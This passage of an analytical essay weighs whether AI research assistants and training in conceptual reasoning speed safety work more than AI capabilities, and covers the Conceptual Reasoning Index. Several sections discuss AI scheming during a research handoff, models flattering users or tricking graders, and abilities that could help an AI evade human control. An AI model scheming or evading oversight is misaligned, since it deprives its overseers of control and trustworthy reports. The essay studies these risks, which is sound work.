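Lau and Golder recommend research into whether Elicit favours certain types of study. They compared lists of papers but did not recalculate the original reviews' results using only the papers Elicit selected, so their comparison doesn't show whether leaving out the missing studies would change any conclusions. Such comparisons can measure how well Elicit follows the procedure for a systematic review, but not whether its users make better decisions.

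To measure judgement, researchers could randomly assign analysts to work with or without a research assistant and ask everyone the same questions. The questions would need answers that the analysts couldn't look up but the researchers could soon check, such as whether a large medical trial that is about to report will find a benefit. The researchers could score the analysts' conclusions as well as their speed. They could also give a third group a general chatbot to find out whether the specialised tool adds anything.

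Such a trial would need about 350 analysts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 60% reached the right conclusion without the assistant and 70% did with it. Asking each person many questions would reduce that number. The trial would still provide only indirect evidence about questions whose answers can't be checked, such as those on AI policy.

### What scientists do with the time

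The largest recent estimates of time saved come from scientists' own reports on AI in general. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of more than 600 scientists with about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and an inventory of over 2,600 specialised scientific models. The scientists surveyed said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. Most of the lead researchers work at Google or Google DeepMind, which sell AI to scientists.

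In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a Scientific American article about the study, Hall reports that the 637 scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking the AI's output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours saved don't already allow for checking, someone who spends a quarter of them on it saves just over five hours.

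The survey also gives some reason to doubt that faster work leads to better choices of what to study. Scientists reported a shift towards safer questions, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. An assistant that produces more hypotheses is of little use to a laboratory that can't test the ones it has. Better advice on which hypothesis to test first could be very useful, but hours saved would be a poor measure of its value.

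Scientists use AI to help choose research questions. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a special ChatGPT plan. When looking for a research direction, scientists often asked the AI to propose one, but when developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. Still, more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages were about reading and writing.

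After about two-thirds of their requests, these scientists did not ask the AI to clarify, check or revise its work. The answers may have been good, or the scientists may have checked them elsewhere or trusted them too readily. They followed up more often on requests that needed greater expertise, which suggests they were at least somewhat selective about what to trust.

### Which fields use AI most

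AI researchers use general assistants much more than their numbers would suggest. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions. A Korean developers' forum gives the figures by field in its summary of the study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). The sessions took place in August and September 2026, in the Claude app and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent:

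| Field | Share of the world's researchers | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and machine learning | 1.2% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Computer science | 4.3% | 11.9% | 32.7% |

AI and machine learning had about four times their proportional share of Claude sessions and nearly 13 times their share of Claude Code sessions. Chemistry and medicine, where people spend more time in laboratories or with patients, had less than their share. OpenAI's data show a similar pattern. According to Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026), people doing advanced research with ChatGPT in 2025 used it most for computer science, data science and AI. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) reports that users working on advanced science and maths sent coding messages nearly 12 times as often as typical users.

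The session data measure use but don't show whether it helped, since one session might save a week and another might waste an hour. Anthropic's sample covers only personal subscriptions, so it probably leaves out much of the work at AI companies. It also groups safety researchers with people who make models more capable.

AI research may still benefit more than most fields because AI agents can run its experiments on computers. A biologist who reads papers twice as fast still has to wait for cells to grow. According to the Korean summary, Anthropic's economic model suggests that current AI could roughly double research output in computer science and statistics, and that automating every step that needs no physical work could multiply output by up to 15 or 16. Anthropic presents these as scenarios that depend on its assumptions, not as forecasts. A shortage of computing power could keep AI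 developers' gains well below those figures.

Policy analysis, philosophy and conceptual safety research don't need laboratories, so good tools could speed them up. Social scientists already account for a disproportionate share of Claude app use, though apart from economists they make little use of Claude Code. In early 2026, Anthropic surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists for a continuing study of how coding agents affect research productivity. Economists were the most frequent users of these agents, at 39%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds men use AI coding agents more*.

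These figures describe general assistants, but a specialised tool can have a very different mix of users. Elicit focuses on drug companies, so a larger share of its work is probably medical. This is a reason to build specialised products rather than improve the general models that AI researchers use so heavily. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) also notes that scientists use Claude most where it already performs well, not on the problems they consider hardest. Better reasoning support might therefore shift use towards fields that depend on it.

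### The usage data that would settle the question

Elicit could estimate its effect on each field with a simple calculation:

gain for a field = share of its researchers who use Elicit × their extra output compared with their next best tool

The comparison with the next best tool matters because AI developers have some of the best alternatives. Suppose Elicit makes researchers 10% more productive than they would be with no AI. It then adds about 2% for a policy analyst whose usual chatbot already provides an 8% gain, and nothing for an AI developer whose agent already provides 10%. In this invented example, Elicit helps the analyst more than the developer even if the developer uses it every day, though a count of sessions would suggest the opposite.

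To fill in the formula, Elicit would need to know how many of its users work on AI capabilities, AI safety and policy. Anthropic had a language model label each session by field and kept only the labels, which protected users' unpublished work. In a test on 5,000 artificial transcripts, the labels were right 83% of the time for broad fields and 74% for narrower ones.

Those error rates would be a serious problem for a field as small as AI safety. Suppose 200 of 10,000 AI research sessions concern safety, and the model labels all 200 correctly but mislabels 3% of the rest as safety work. It would add 294 false cases to the 200 real ones, so most of the sessions labeled as safety work would be about something else. Asking users what they work on would be more accurate, at least for those willing to answer.

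The extra output researchers get from using Elicit is harder to measure than the share of users. Elicit could offer free access to randomly chosen researchers in each field, let the others keep their usual tools, and compare what both groups completed over several months. It would have to subtract the time researchers spent checking its answers from any time saved, and have experts judge the finished work without knowing who had used Elicit. A capabilities team that reads faster but waits just as long for computing power would show little gain in this comparison, even if its members reported saving many hours.

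## Training models to judge arguments that no experiment can settle

Finding relevant studies is little help with a question that no study addresses. Nobody can test two ways of governing superhuman AI and keep the better one, and a plan for controlling such a system may have to work the first time. People who study these questions mostly have to compare arguments, so a model that helps them has to tell good arguments from bad ones.

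Researchers use the term "conceptual reasoning" for reasoning about questions that have no available ground truth and no agreed method for answering them. Philosophy is the standard example, but forecasts of the distant future and many questions in AI safety also qualify. Caspar Oesterheld works on improving models' conceptual reasoning at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Much of this work has been a collaboration with Anthropic, according to *Caspar Oesterheld*, a profile published by MATS, a training programme for safety researchers.

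The aim is to make AI able to help with conceptual safety research sooner, relative to its general capabilities, which would make the project differential in the sequencing sense. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that once models can do work that reduces AI risk as well as human experts, AI-assisted output might far exceed what people produce unaided. How early this happens relative to the arrival of dangerous abilities could largely determine whether people deal with the risks in time.

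Like Ought, they expect such work to lag because training depends on plentiful data and reliable feedback. They cite an early 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that AI agents had significantly worse judgement than human experts, although the agents seemed exceptionally strong on problems where progress is easy to check.

### Convincing wrong answers

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, made a similar case in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025). "Slop" means poor AI output that looks fine at first glance. When Demski asked models for help with technical problems, he got proofs that looked right but assumed, in one step, what they were supposed to prove. With newer models, he took longer to find the errors. He worried that an AI company's safety team might ask an early, powerful AI how to control a much stronger one, receive a plausible but mistaken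 plan, and act on it.

Demski therefore suggested that safety researchers work on some problems they would normally avoid because they count as capabilities research. He wanted models to apply what they know in every context where it matters, to put valid reasoning ahead of reaching a desired conclusion, and to recognise the limits of their knowledge. Mathematics is a weaker example now, because developers have trained models heavily on problems with checkable answers. Researchers still can't check a safety plan that way when the system it covers doesn't exist yet.

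One reader asked how an AI that produces slop could be good enough to build a stronger AI. Demski answered that people can quickly test whether a change to a model helps immediately, and discard it if it doesn't. Long-term effects are much harder to test, so mistakes about them could go undetected.

Readers also discussed whether such work would change the order in which abilities arrive. One pointed out that safety researchers could get more helpful models by doing nothing for six months, but they would be no better prepared at the end of it. This reader thought some improvements would help safety research without removing the main obstacles to dangerous AI, and supported working on those.

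### Handing safety research to AI

Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny want models to have this skill early because of a possible handoff, in which an AI company defers to its models on most questions of research and strategy instead of waiting for people to check the work. They argue that the models would have to be broadly aligned, good at AI research and good at messy conceptual problems. They also think a handoff is safer with less capable models, so they want models to have the necessary skills before general capabilities advance much further.

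Supporters of this argument imagine a fairly careful company with a short lead over a reckless rival. The company has to judge how dangerous its models are, design safeguards, negotiate with governments and work out how to train successors it can trust. One guess is that this would take people 25 to 125 years. If the company has three months, its AI systems must work 100 to 500 times as fast as people. Systems that think 50 times as fast as people, run in large numbers and never sleep might manage that. But if people have to understand and check the work, the speedup may be closer to tenfold, and the company would get only two and a half years' worth of human work done in those three months.

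Working without these checks is disastrous if the AI is scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to cooperate. A weaker model is less likely to deceive the company during testing, so the company should use the weakest one that can do the job. Suppose the company's fifth generation of models would, by default, be the first to match good human researchers at conceptual reasoning. If better training data achieves this in the fourth generation, the company can stop there. The fourth-generation model is easier to test, and the company can use the time saved to test it more.

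This benefit depends on the company stopping. If it trains models until a fixed date regardless of their abilities, it will still reach the fifth generation, and that model may be better at scheming because it reasons better. If the company never hands its research over to AI, human checking will limit progress, and better conceptual reasoning will help less. The figures are also guesses, and if AI had to work only ten times as fast as people, the company might not need to give up checking.

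A failed handoff also removes other chances of avoiding disaster. If a company loses control of its models in the first month, it can no longer benefit from a rival's setback or a government intervention that might have come by the sixth month.

### How the index scores judgement

To train models in conceptual reasoning, developers need a way to score it. Cooper and colleagues introduced the Conceptual Reasoning Index for this purpose in August 2026. It combines three benchmarks: LMCA, ACCoRD and DTBench. Four of the six authors work at Redwood Research and two at Anthropic.

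LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) contains 560 texts that take a position and 1,461 arguments against them. The subjects include philosophy, the risks of advanced AI, and decision theory (the study of how to choose rationally). A model rates the quality of each argument and is scored on how closely its ratings match those of human experts, so scoring it doesn't require deciding whether the position itself is true.

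In an invented example, the position is that governments should not license AI models because no licensing system has kept every dangerous product off the market. One objection is that drug licensing has prevented a lot of harm without being perfect, which undermines the assumption that licensing must be perfect to be worthwhile. Another is that some dangerous products are also useful, which may be true but hardly affects the argument. A model that rated both objections highly because they were clearly written would do badly on this item.

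The expert raters follow a detailed rubric. An earlier version of the dataset had seven criteria, including whether an objection was correct, how strong it was, how central its target was to the position, and how much of its text added nothing. Each rating took at least several minutes and sometimes more than half an hour.

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments, and other researchers rated some of them too, for a total of 2,140 ratings. For a validation set of about 50 arguments, four to six people rated each one independently and then spent seven or eight hours discussing their ratings. The raters agreed with one another more closely than with the models, which suggests that the ratings reflect more than one person's taste. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the ratings are correct, because a small group of researchers with similar interests may make the same mistakes.

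ACCoRD, or Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains, tests whether a model's answers fit together. One instance of a model gives the probability of A, and another gives the probability that A and B are both true. The first answer should be at least as high as the second. For example, a model fails if it gives a 20% chance that some AI system will be conscious by 2040, but a 25% chance that one will be conscious and have legal rights by then. Other items use preferences instead of probabilities. Models generated nearly 14,000 of these constraints, but the index uses only the 567 that the researchers checked and approved themselves. A good score shows only that a model has avoided one kind of bad reasoning, because consistent answers can all be wrong.

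DTBench, the Decision Theory Benchmark, contributes 407 handwritten multiple-choice questions to the index. Oesterheld wrote most of them. They cover situations where someone has accurately predicted what a model will do, or where a model deals with copies or near copies of itself. As an invented example, suppose a model plays a game with a near copy. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. How likely must they be to make the same choice before evidential decision theory recommends cooperating?

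Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by the results one should expect on learning that one has taken it. If q is the probability that the two make the same choice:

expected points from cooperating = 3q

expected points from defecting = q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 3q

Cooperating is better when q is more than two-thirds. Causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, always recommends defecting, because that earns one more point whatever the copy does. Philosophers disagree about which theory is right, but the question still has a correct answer. The index leaves out another 130 DTBench questions about which approach a model favours.

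### The weights and the ceiling

The index gives LMCA most of the weight:

index = 0.6 × LMCA + 0.2 × ACCoRD + 0.2 × DTBench

On each benchmark, 0 represents random guessing and 100 the highest possible score. A score of 100 on LMCA would mean reproducing the human ratings exactly, including their random variation. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the disagreement between experts that an ideal judge would score about 85. They expect an ideal model could score about 100 on DTBench, and a perfectly consistent model scores 100 on ACCoRD. The highest achievable score on the index is therefore about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

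On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the top score, 73.6 (95% confidence interval ±2.1). Little of the remaining gap is likely to come from DTBench, where another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, answered 98% of questions correctly. If Opus 5 did about as well on DTBench, it earned roughly 54 of the 71 points realistically available from LMCA and ACCoRD.

DTBench may have been the easiest part to master because its questions have definite answers. It tests whether a model can reason accurately about strange situations, which is useful, but a model could learn much of that skill from ordinary logic and mathematics. LMCA is closer to the skill that a handoff would require.

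The index tests whether models can recognise a good argument. Cooper and colleagues hope to add a test of whether models can come up with one, and they have a method for it. One model writes a new objection to a position that already has, say, three rated objections. A second model receives the rubric and the three rated examples, then rates the new objection. Cooper and colleagues report that the second model's ratings are fairly accurate. These ratings could also be used to train models to write arguments, though a model trained this way might learn to exploit the second model's mistakes.

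### Whether the skill rises with general capability

Scores on the index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. The trend follows each company's most generally capable model at the time of release. A higher score alone is therefore poor evidence of differential progress, as with the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined.

The trend also limits how much time a training project could save. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA scores will start to approach their ceiling about a year after August 2026. If so, training models to match these ratings could give them that skill at most a year sooner. Training might make a more lasting difference to abilities that LMCA doesn't measure, such as finding an important argument that nobody has thought of, or keeping track of a disagreement over months of research.

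However, the models don't rank in quite the same order on this index as they do elsewhere. Claude Fable 5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many other benchmarks, but not on this index. When Fable 5 refused to answer a question, Cooper and colleagues used Opus 5's answer instead. This probably raised Fable 5's score, but Fable 5 still scored lower than Opus 5. Because of the substitution, the gap isn't simply the result of Fable 5 losing points for refusals.

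These mismatches suggest that conceptual reasoning is not exactly the same as general capability, but they don't show that the two are very different. Closely related abilities will often rank a few strong models differently, especially when the scores have margins of error of about two points. A better test would be to predict each model's index score from its general capability and release date, then check whether the remaining differences are larger than chance would produce. That test wouldn't rule out separating the two abilities further through deliberate training.

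### Would it improve anyway?

The essay *A basic case for differentially accelerating conceptual reasoning capabilities* argues for making AI better at this kind of reasoning. Supporters expect companies to neglect it because customers can't easily compare models on research questions that take decades to settle, good training data is scarce, and flaws in a model's judgement may go unnoticed until much later.

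Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, gives some reason to doubt that special effort is necessary. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks sufficiently advanced AI will probably become capable by default of the kind of philosophy that people would endorse after reflection. He adds that getting this capability earlier might be important. This kind of philosophy is narrower than conceptual research as a whole. The rising index scores fit his view. Supporters of special effort can accept it too, because their argument is about timing, but they then need to show that outsiders can make a noticeable difference before general progress does.

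Supporters of such projects tend to think that outsiders can easily improve conceptual reasoning, because companies have ignored it, but can hardly affect general capabilities, because companies have already tried everything easy. A critic argues that these two beliefs are hard to combine if conceptual reasoning overlaps with general capabilities. Any easy improvements that remain could then speed up AI in general, and if none remain, the project will achieve little.

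Oesterheld replies with an analogy about Ainu, a language that very few people still speak. One of its last speakers might want language models to discuss ethics in Ainu, and could surely make them much better at this by providing examples of the language. This ability overlaps heavily with discussing ethics in English, which the speaker couldn't improve much. So an outsider can easily improve an ability that overlaps with general capabilities and still have little influence over general capabilities.

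The analogy shows that the beliefs are compatible, but it is less clear whether they are true of philosophy. A model that does not know Ainu mostly needs vocabulary and grammar, which do not help with programming, whereas a model that is bad at philosophy may lack something more widely useful, such as the habit of looking for counterexamples.

Oesterheld thinks part of the problem is narrow. While working on decision theory questions, he and his colleagues saw older Claude models justify a choice by claiming that 0 is greater than 1, a kind of mistake he doesn't recall them making in other mathematics. A few examples might be enough to teach a model to use its existing mathematical ability in this unfamiliar setting. He also says prompting alone can often improve models a lot on fairly narrow philosophical tasks. This would elicit abilities they already have, with little effect on general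 ability. But newer general models have almost mastered DTBench, so general progress can close such gaps too.

### Shared obstacles

The critic mainly worries that the same weaknesses hold back both safety research and AI research. Current models are poor at working out what is true, at messy conceptual problems, and at tasks with no ground truth. Someone inventing a new network architecture also has to choose a promising idea before there is proof it will work. Training that makes models better at judging unproven ideas in philosophy may also make them better at judging them in AI research. The critic accepts that narrow philosophical skill would be less useful for AI research, but doubts that anyone can improve that skill alone.

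Oesterheld agrees that there would be some spillover but expects it to be small. Because experiments can show whether an idea in AI research works, developers can have a model try a task an enormous number of times and reward the one attempt that contains a clever new idea. In philosophy, nobody could reliably tell that attempt from the confused ones. Training on tasks with measurable results is therefore a much better way to make models creative at AI research, and Oesterheld would consider philosophical training almost last for that purpose.

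He adds that some philosophical questions, such as what is morally right, don't come down to predictions about the world, whereas AI research ultimately does. Capabilities researchers have also told him that the philosophy datasets he proposes are too far from what models do in practice to help much.

His argument is strongest for experiments that are quick and cheap. A company can't run a thousand full-sized training runs to find the best design, so its researchers have to judge which results from small experiments will hold at a larger scale and which ideas deserve scarce computing power. Better conceptual reasoning could help with those choices. The transfer experiments described earlier are consistent with either view, since some open-ended training barely affected scores on general tests, while training on office work improved software engineering.

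### Techniques that others can reuse

A method may spread even if a dataset doesn't. The critic's example is "Let's think step by step", the prompting technique that developers later built into reasoning models. If researchers found an equally effective way to bring out philosophical judgement, companies could use it for whatever they wanted.

Oesterheld largely accepts this. He doesn't think inventing general training techniques is the most useful work for his side, because other researchers are likely to find any technique that works well in many fields. He suggests recording philosophers' discussions to make training data, building benchmarks, and doing the routine work of adapting existing methods to philosophy. For example, developers already use one model to grade another's answers, but somebody has to write suitable philosophical questions and grading instructions.

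Some methods, such as scoring an argument by a model's opinion of it, might be useful mainly for questions without checkable answers, which would suit Ought's strategy. But AI companies also want better grading of open-ended work, including research proposals, so they might use these methods outside philosophy too.

The LMCA grading method's narrow focus would slow down a company that wanted to adapt it to grade proposals for AI experiments, but would not stop the company. The company could copy the set-up in a day. However, the method's accuracy depends partly on seeing expert ratings of other arguments about the same position, so the company would need its own experts to rate many proposals. Cooper and colleagues require people to request access to LMCA, which gives them some control over who uses the ratings. The critic would also like researchers to expose projects like this to public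 criticism and to decide in advance how they will handle dangerous findings.

### Ability and trust

A company would need capable models that it trusts before it could hand safety research over to them. The critic expects trust to be harder to achieve than capability. Models can flatter users, answer dishonestly and behave in ways their developers didn't intend, and more intensive training may cause further problems. Conceptual skill, by contrast, may emerge as models become more capable. On this view, people who want a successful handoff would do better to work directly on alignment.

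Carlsmith makes a similar distinction between capability and disposition. Philosophers often ask how a concept such as knowledge or fairness applies to an unusual case. AI systems will have to do the same when they meet situations their training didn't cover. They need to be both capable of doing this in a way people would endorse and disposed to do so. Carlsmith considers disposition the bigger worry. He thinks the problem resembles the general one of getting models to do high-quality conceptual research, but could be harder because philosophical work is especially difficult to evaluate.

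The index mostly measures capability. A model that matches expert ratings when asked may still praise a weak argument because a user likes it. A company could not assume that a model that scored 91 would give trustworthy advice on the company's own safety plans.

Oesterheld answers that current models are aligned enough that improving their skills makes them more useful. He finds Claude Opus 5.5, for example, much more helpful for empirical alignment research than Opus 4.1. He also thinks fixing many kinds of misalignment would look much like ordinary capabilities work. For instance, if a model has learned to trick its graders, developers need graders that are harder to trick.

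His example is good evidence about research that people can test. If Opus 5.5 suggests a bad experiment, the results may reveal the mistake. A subtle bias in a conceptual argument could go unnoticed much longer, so the critic's concern about trust matters most there. But a company can benefit without handing over all its research. Researchers can ask an imperfect model for objections to a plan and judge those objections themselves, which requires much less trust than letting the model choose the plan.

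### Whether weak reasoning keeps models safe

In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (27 November 2026), williawa raised a different objection. According to williawa, current models are already somewhat misaligned, and their relative weakness at conceptual reasoning does much to stop this from turning into scheming. A model may have unwanted tendencies that appear only in some situations. If it became better at thinking about its own aims, it might combine these tendencies into a consistent goal and act on it.

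In that case, the training would make consistently misaligned models arrive earlier relative to other capabilities, so people would have less time to get useful work out of models that are strong at narrower tasks but not yet dangerous in this way. Because williawa also doubts that the training would improve conceptual reasoning as intended, the danger would have to come from a partial success, such as models that are more coherent but no better at safety research.

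In a passage that williawa quotes, the essay in favour of the training calls faster scheming "a much more important downside than the effect on timelines", but predicts that conceptual reasoning will speed up safety work more than scheming. The dispute is therefore partly about which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either.

The two sides also disagree about what to hold constant. Supporters of an early handoff compare two models that are equally good at conceptual reasoning. The one that reached that level through special training can be weaker in other respects, so it should be worse at deceiving its developers. Opponents compare two models with the same general capabilities, only one of which has had the special training. If williawa is right, that one is more dangerous. Both comparisons could be correct. The first matters more if companies stop training once a model can do the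 safety work, and the second matters more if they keep training anyway.

The two objections to the project also assume different things about conceptual reasoning. The critic who worries about shared obstacles thinks it is hard to separate from general capabilities, while williawa thinks weakness at it is almost independent of overall capability. If williawa is right, improving conceptual reasoning should do little to speed up AI research, but it could remove a safeguard sooner than general progress would.

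ACCoRD rewards models for having consistent beliefs and preferences, and Demski wanted models to apply their good values in every context. But williawa fears the same consistency in a model with bad values. Before training models to be more consistent, a developer would want good evidence about which values they would end up following consistently.

Oesterheld also worries that projects in his own field could make a real difference to abilities that would help an AI evade human control, if companies are not deliberately improving those abilities. He is less concerned about helping to automate AI research, because he thinks companies are already trying so hard to do this that outsiders can add little.

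### Results that would change the argument

The critic would reconsider if researchers improved a narrow ability in a language model by a method that had no wider use. To look for such a case, they could train one copy of a current model on rated philosophical arguments and another on the same amount of ordinary open-ended material. They would then test both on new philosophical arguments and on AI research tasks, including choosing between expensive experiments. If the first copy were much better than the second at philosophy but no better at AI research, the worry about shared obstacles would be weaker. If it improved about as much at both, Oesterheld's expectation of small spillovers would be wrong.

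This experiment would test only the data. To test whether the method could be reused, a second team could try to adapt it to AI research and record how much new data and expert time that took. If the method worked almost unchanged, that would support the critic, even if the original dataset had no measurable spillover.

To test whether a model can be trusted, researchers could ask it to rate the same argument for users who support its conclusion and users who oppose it. If training in conceptual reasoning made the ratings more accurate but they still shifted just as much with the user's view, that would suggest that ability was no longer the main limit. If the ratings also shifted less, supporters of the training could say it had improved some of the behaviour that a handoff depends on.

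To test williawa's claim, researchers would need models with similar general capabilities but different levels of conceptual reasoning. They could give the models the same range of safety tests and measure how consistently any unwanted behaviour appeared across situations. If the better reasoners misbehaved more consistently, that would be a strong argument against the training. Good behaviour would be harder to interpret, because a model that had become better at scheming might also have become better at recognising a test.

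## Weighing a benefit against faster AI progress

A company that builds reasoning support can still expect to speed up AI a little, even if it chooses its data and features carefully. AI safety researchers disagree about how it should decide whether the benefit is worth it. Paul Christiano would estimate the benefit and the harm and subtract one from the other. Dan Hendrycks would avoid speeding up AI as a matter of policy. Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worries that some safety research needs years that can't be recovered once lost. Caspar Oesterheld would ask what else the same people could do with their time.

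### Christiano: count the effect

Christiano thinks that one unit of safety progress with no effect on capabilities is worse than ten units of safety progress with one unit of capabilities progress. He would judge a project roughly like this:

value = safety progress − X × acceleration of AI

X is the amount of safety progress that one unit of acceleration cancels out. The first project is worth 1 and the second is worth 10 − X, so the second is better when X is below 9.

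Christiano also thinks the acceleration is usually small. If 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored their side effects on capabilities, he expects they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He guesses that adding 10% more capabilities researchers would speed it up by only about 3%, because they would partly duplicate existing work and because AI also depends on computing power. Safety researchers should add less than that, since they aren't trying to speed AI up. If each adds a tenth as much as a capabilities researcher, which is Christiano's guess elsewhere, the total is 0.3%. It would reach 1% only if each added about a third as much. If powerful AI is ten years away, a 0.3% speedup brings it forward by 11 days and a 1% speedup by about five weeks.

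To compare this harm with the benefit, Christiano offered another formula in the comments under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a 2023 essay from staff at the AI safety company Conjecture:

harm as a share of the benefit = A × B × C

A is the share of AI researchers who work on existential safety, which he put at 1% to 10%. B is how much they speed up capabilities compared with working on capabilities directly, which he guessed was 10%. C is how many months of safety progress make up for one month of faster capabilities, which he set at 10. The harm then comes to between 1% and 10% of the benefit. His own figure was about 1%, partly because he thinks capabilities research accounts for less than 30% of what brings powerful AI closer. More computing power and experience with products also contribute.

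Christiano thinks his critics mainly disagree with him about B. Many of them seem to put it near 100%, which raises the harm to between 10% and 100% of the benefit. For the safety work they consider most valuable, some seem to put B ten times higher still, which makes the harm at least as large as the benefit. One critic cited Christiano's own early work on human feedback as an example. He replied that when people concerned about safety have sped AI up, they have mostly done it on purpose, as when OpenAI trained GPT-3.

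That reply limits how useful the formula is to a company like Elicit. Christiano was estimating the accidental effects of a whole research field, and an average over a field is a poor guide to one project. Someone who makes AI better at research is improving a capability on purpose, so B could be close to 100%.

### Hendrycks: keep side effects to a minimum

Hendrycks wants safety researchers to try to minimize capabilities externalities instead of aiming for a good ratio of benefit to harm. People who weigh the two case by case have to guess at effects years away, and they usually hope to find that their own work is good. With so much uncertainty, they can find a plausible argument for almost any answer.

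Even an honest estimate can mislead, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose projects that noticeably advance capabilities have an average net value of −1, with a standard deviation of 1, and builders' estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 2. If both follow a bell curve, the best guess about a project is:

best guess = average + [1² / (1² + 2²)] × (estimate − average)

A builder who estimates a project's net value at +2 should expect its true value to be −1 + 0.2 × 3 = −0.4. The project looks good mainly because the estimate was too high by chance. The builder should go ahead only if the estimate is above 4, or above 5 if builders also tend to overestimate their own projects by 1.

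Hendrycks would replace the estimate with a measurement of whether the work improves general capabilities. He expects the answer to change over time. He wrote that if making image classifiers resistant to attack ever became the best way to raise their ordinary accuracy, many capabilities researchers would start working on it, and safety researchers should then work on other things.

The policy only makes sense if projects of this kind are harmful on average. If their average value were +1, the same formula would turn an estimate of −2 into +0.4, and a cautious builder would give up a good project. Avoiding whole topics also does damage. Christiano guesses that giving up 30% of possible safety topics would do at least two to four times as much damage as scaling everything down, because more people would crowd into the remaining topics. Hendrycks defines general capability so broadly that his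 policy excludes most ambitious reasoning support before anyone has considered its benefits.

### Soares: protect serial time

In 2022, Soares objected to people who defended their work by claiming that it advanced alignment more than capabilities. He thinks that isn't enough, because some alignment research needs serial time, which is calendar time that extra workers can't replace. Many people can study an AI system's behaviour in parallel, but a theory like general relativity may need one person to spend years rethinking the basic concepts. Sometimes a field has to train a new generation on flawed ideas before anyone sees what is wrong with them.

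In his toy model, alignment needs 25 years of serial research and AGI is 26 years away. A project then completes 900 researcher-years of parallel work but brings AGI two years closer. Alignment fails because this leaves only 24 years for research that needs 25, even though gaining 450 researcher-years for each year lost looks like an excellent trade.

The result depends on there being exactly one spare year. If AGI were 40 years away, the project would leave 13 years to spare and do no harm. If AGI were 20 years away, the serial research would not finish in time even without the project. Nobody knows the date, so the expected harm is the chance that AGI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. If every date in the next 50 years is equally likely, that chance is 4%, and each lost month lowers the chance of finishing the serial research by about 0.17 percentage points.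 The 900 researcher-years might well raise the chance of success by more than 4 points. When the date is uncertain, the loss of serial time has to be weighed against the project's benefits, though that loss may be large.

Christiano rejects the premise that alignment research is serial while capabilities research is parallel, and says Soares gave no real evidence for it. The premise is easier to defend outside research, because legislatures have fixed procedures and governments take time to trust one another. A critic in the dispute over conceptual reasoning doubts that early access to the AI of six months from now would make it much easier for safety advocates in Congress to get bills passed, but expects that such access would help AI labs a lot.

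Soares is fairly positive about unusual theoretical work, even though it might advance capabilities, provided that researchers are careful about publishing large advances. He thinks such work is less likely than mainstream work to bring AGI closer, but that its effect could be large. The effect of mainstream work is usually small, because somebody else would have had the same idea a few months or years later.

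### Oesterheld: compare with the alternatives

Oesterheld gives more weight to what other people will do. He thinks outsiders can add little to the general skills that companies already train, and that this is a stronger reason to avoid such work than any harm it might do. A team should therefore worry less about the side effects of its work than about missing the good it could have done with another project.

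Christiano's guess that 10% more people make progress 3% faster allows a rough comparison of the benefit and the side effect. The other numbers here are invented. If ten outsiders join 10,000 people who are making models better at AI research, the workforce grows by 0.1% and its progress speeds up by about 0.03%, so a goal three years away arrives about eight hours sooner. If the ten instead join 20 people who are making models better at judging policy arguments, progress speeds up by about 13%, and a three-year goal arrives four months sooner. If a tenth of their work on policy arguments also helped AI research, the AI research goal would arrive less than an hour sooner. Choosing a project half as useful to avoid that effect would give up two months of progress on policy arguments.

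Counting people this way leaves out the rare idea worth more than a thousand extra staff. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* also warns against assuming that others would soon have done the same work. Before ChatGPT, it argues, few people worked at the cutting edge and they faced little commercial pressure, so good ideas could go unused. Its example is step-by-step prompting, which a small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew about for a few years before it spread. Christiano doubted that this delay mattered, because the technique only became useful once models were good enough. In any case, competition has grown enormously since then, so Oesterheld's assumption is safer now than it would have been in 2021.

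In a later case, tests of whether GPT-4 could act on its own may have inspired the makers of AutoGPT, an early AI agent. Others were already building similar software, so a safety researcher estimated that the tests had made no more than a few weeks' difference.

The Conjecture essay adds that if every alignment researcher reasoned this way, their small accelerations would add up. A hundred teams that each brought AI forward by eight hours would together bring it forward by 33 days. This is a fair objection to any team that treats eight hours as zero, but the teams' benefits would add up too.

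Oesterheld's approach is least reassuring about abilities that companies aren't trying to improve, such as finding flaws in the schemes developers use to keep AI under control. Because few other people work on such abilities, a small team could have an effect closer to the 13% in the example than the 0.03%.

### Whether small gains compound

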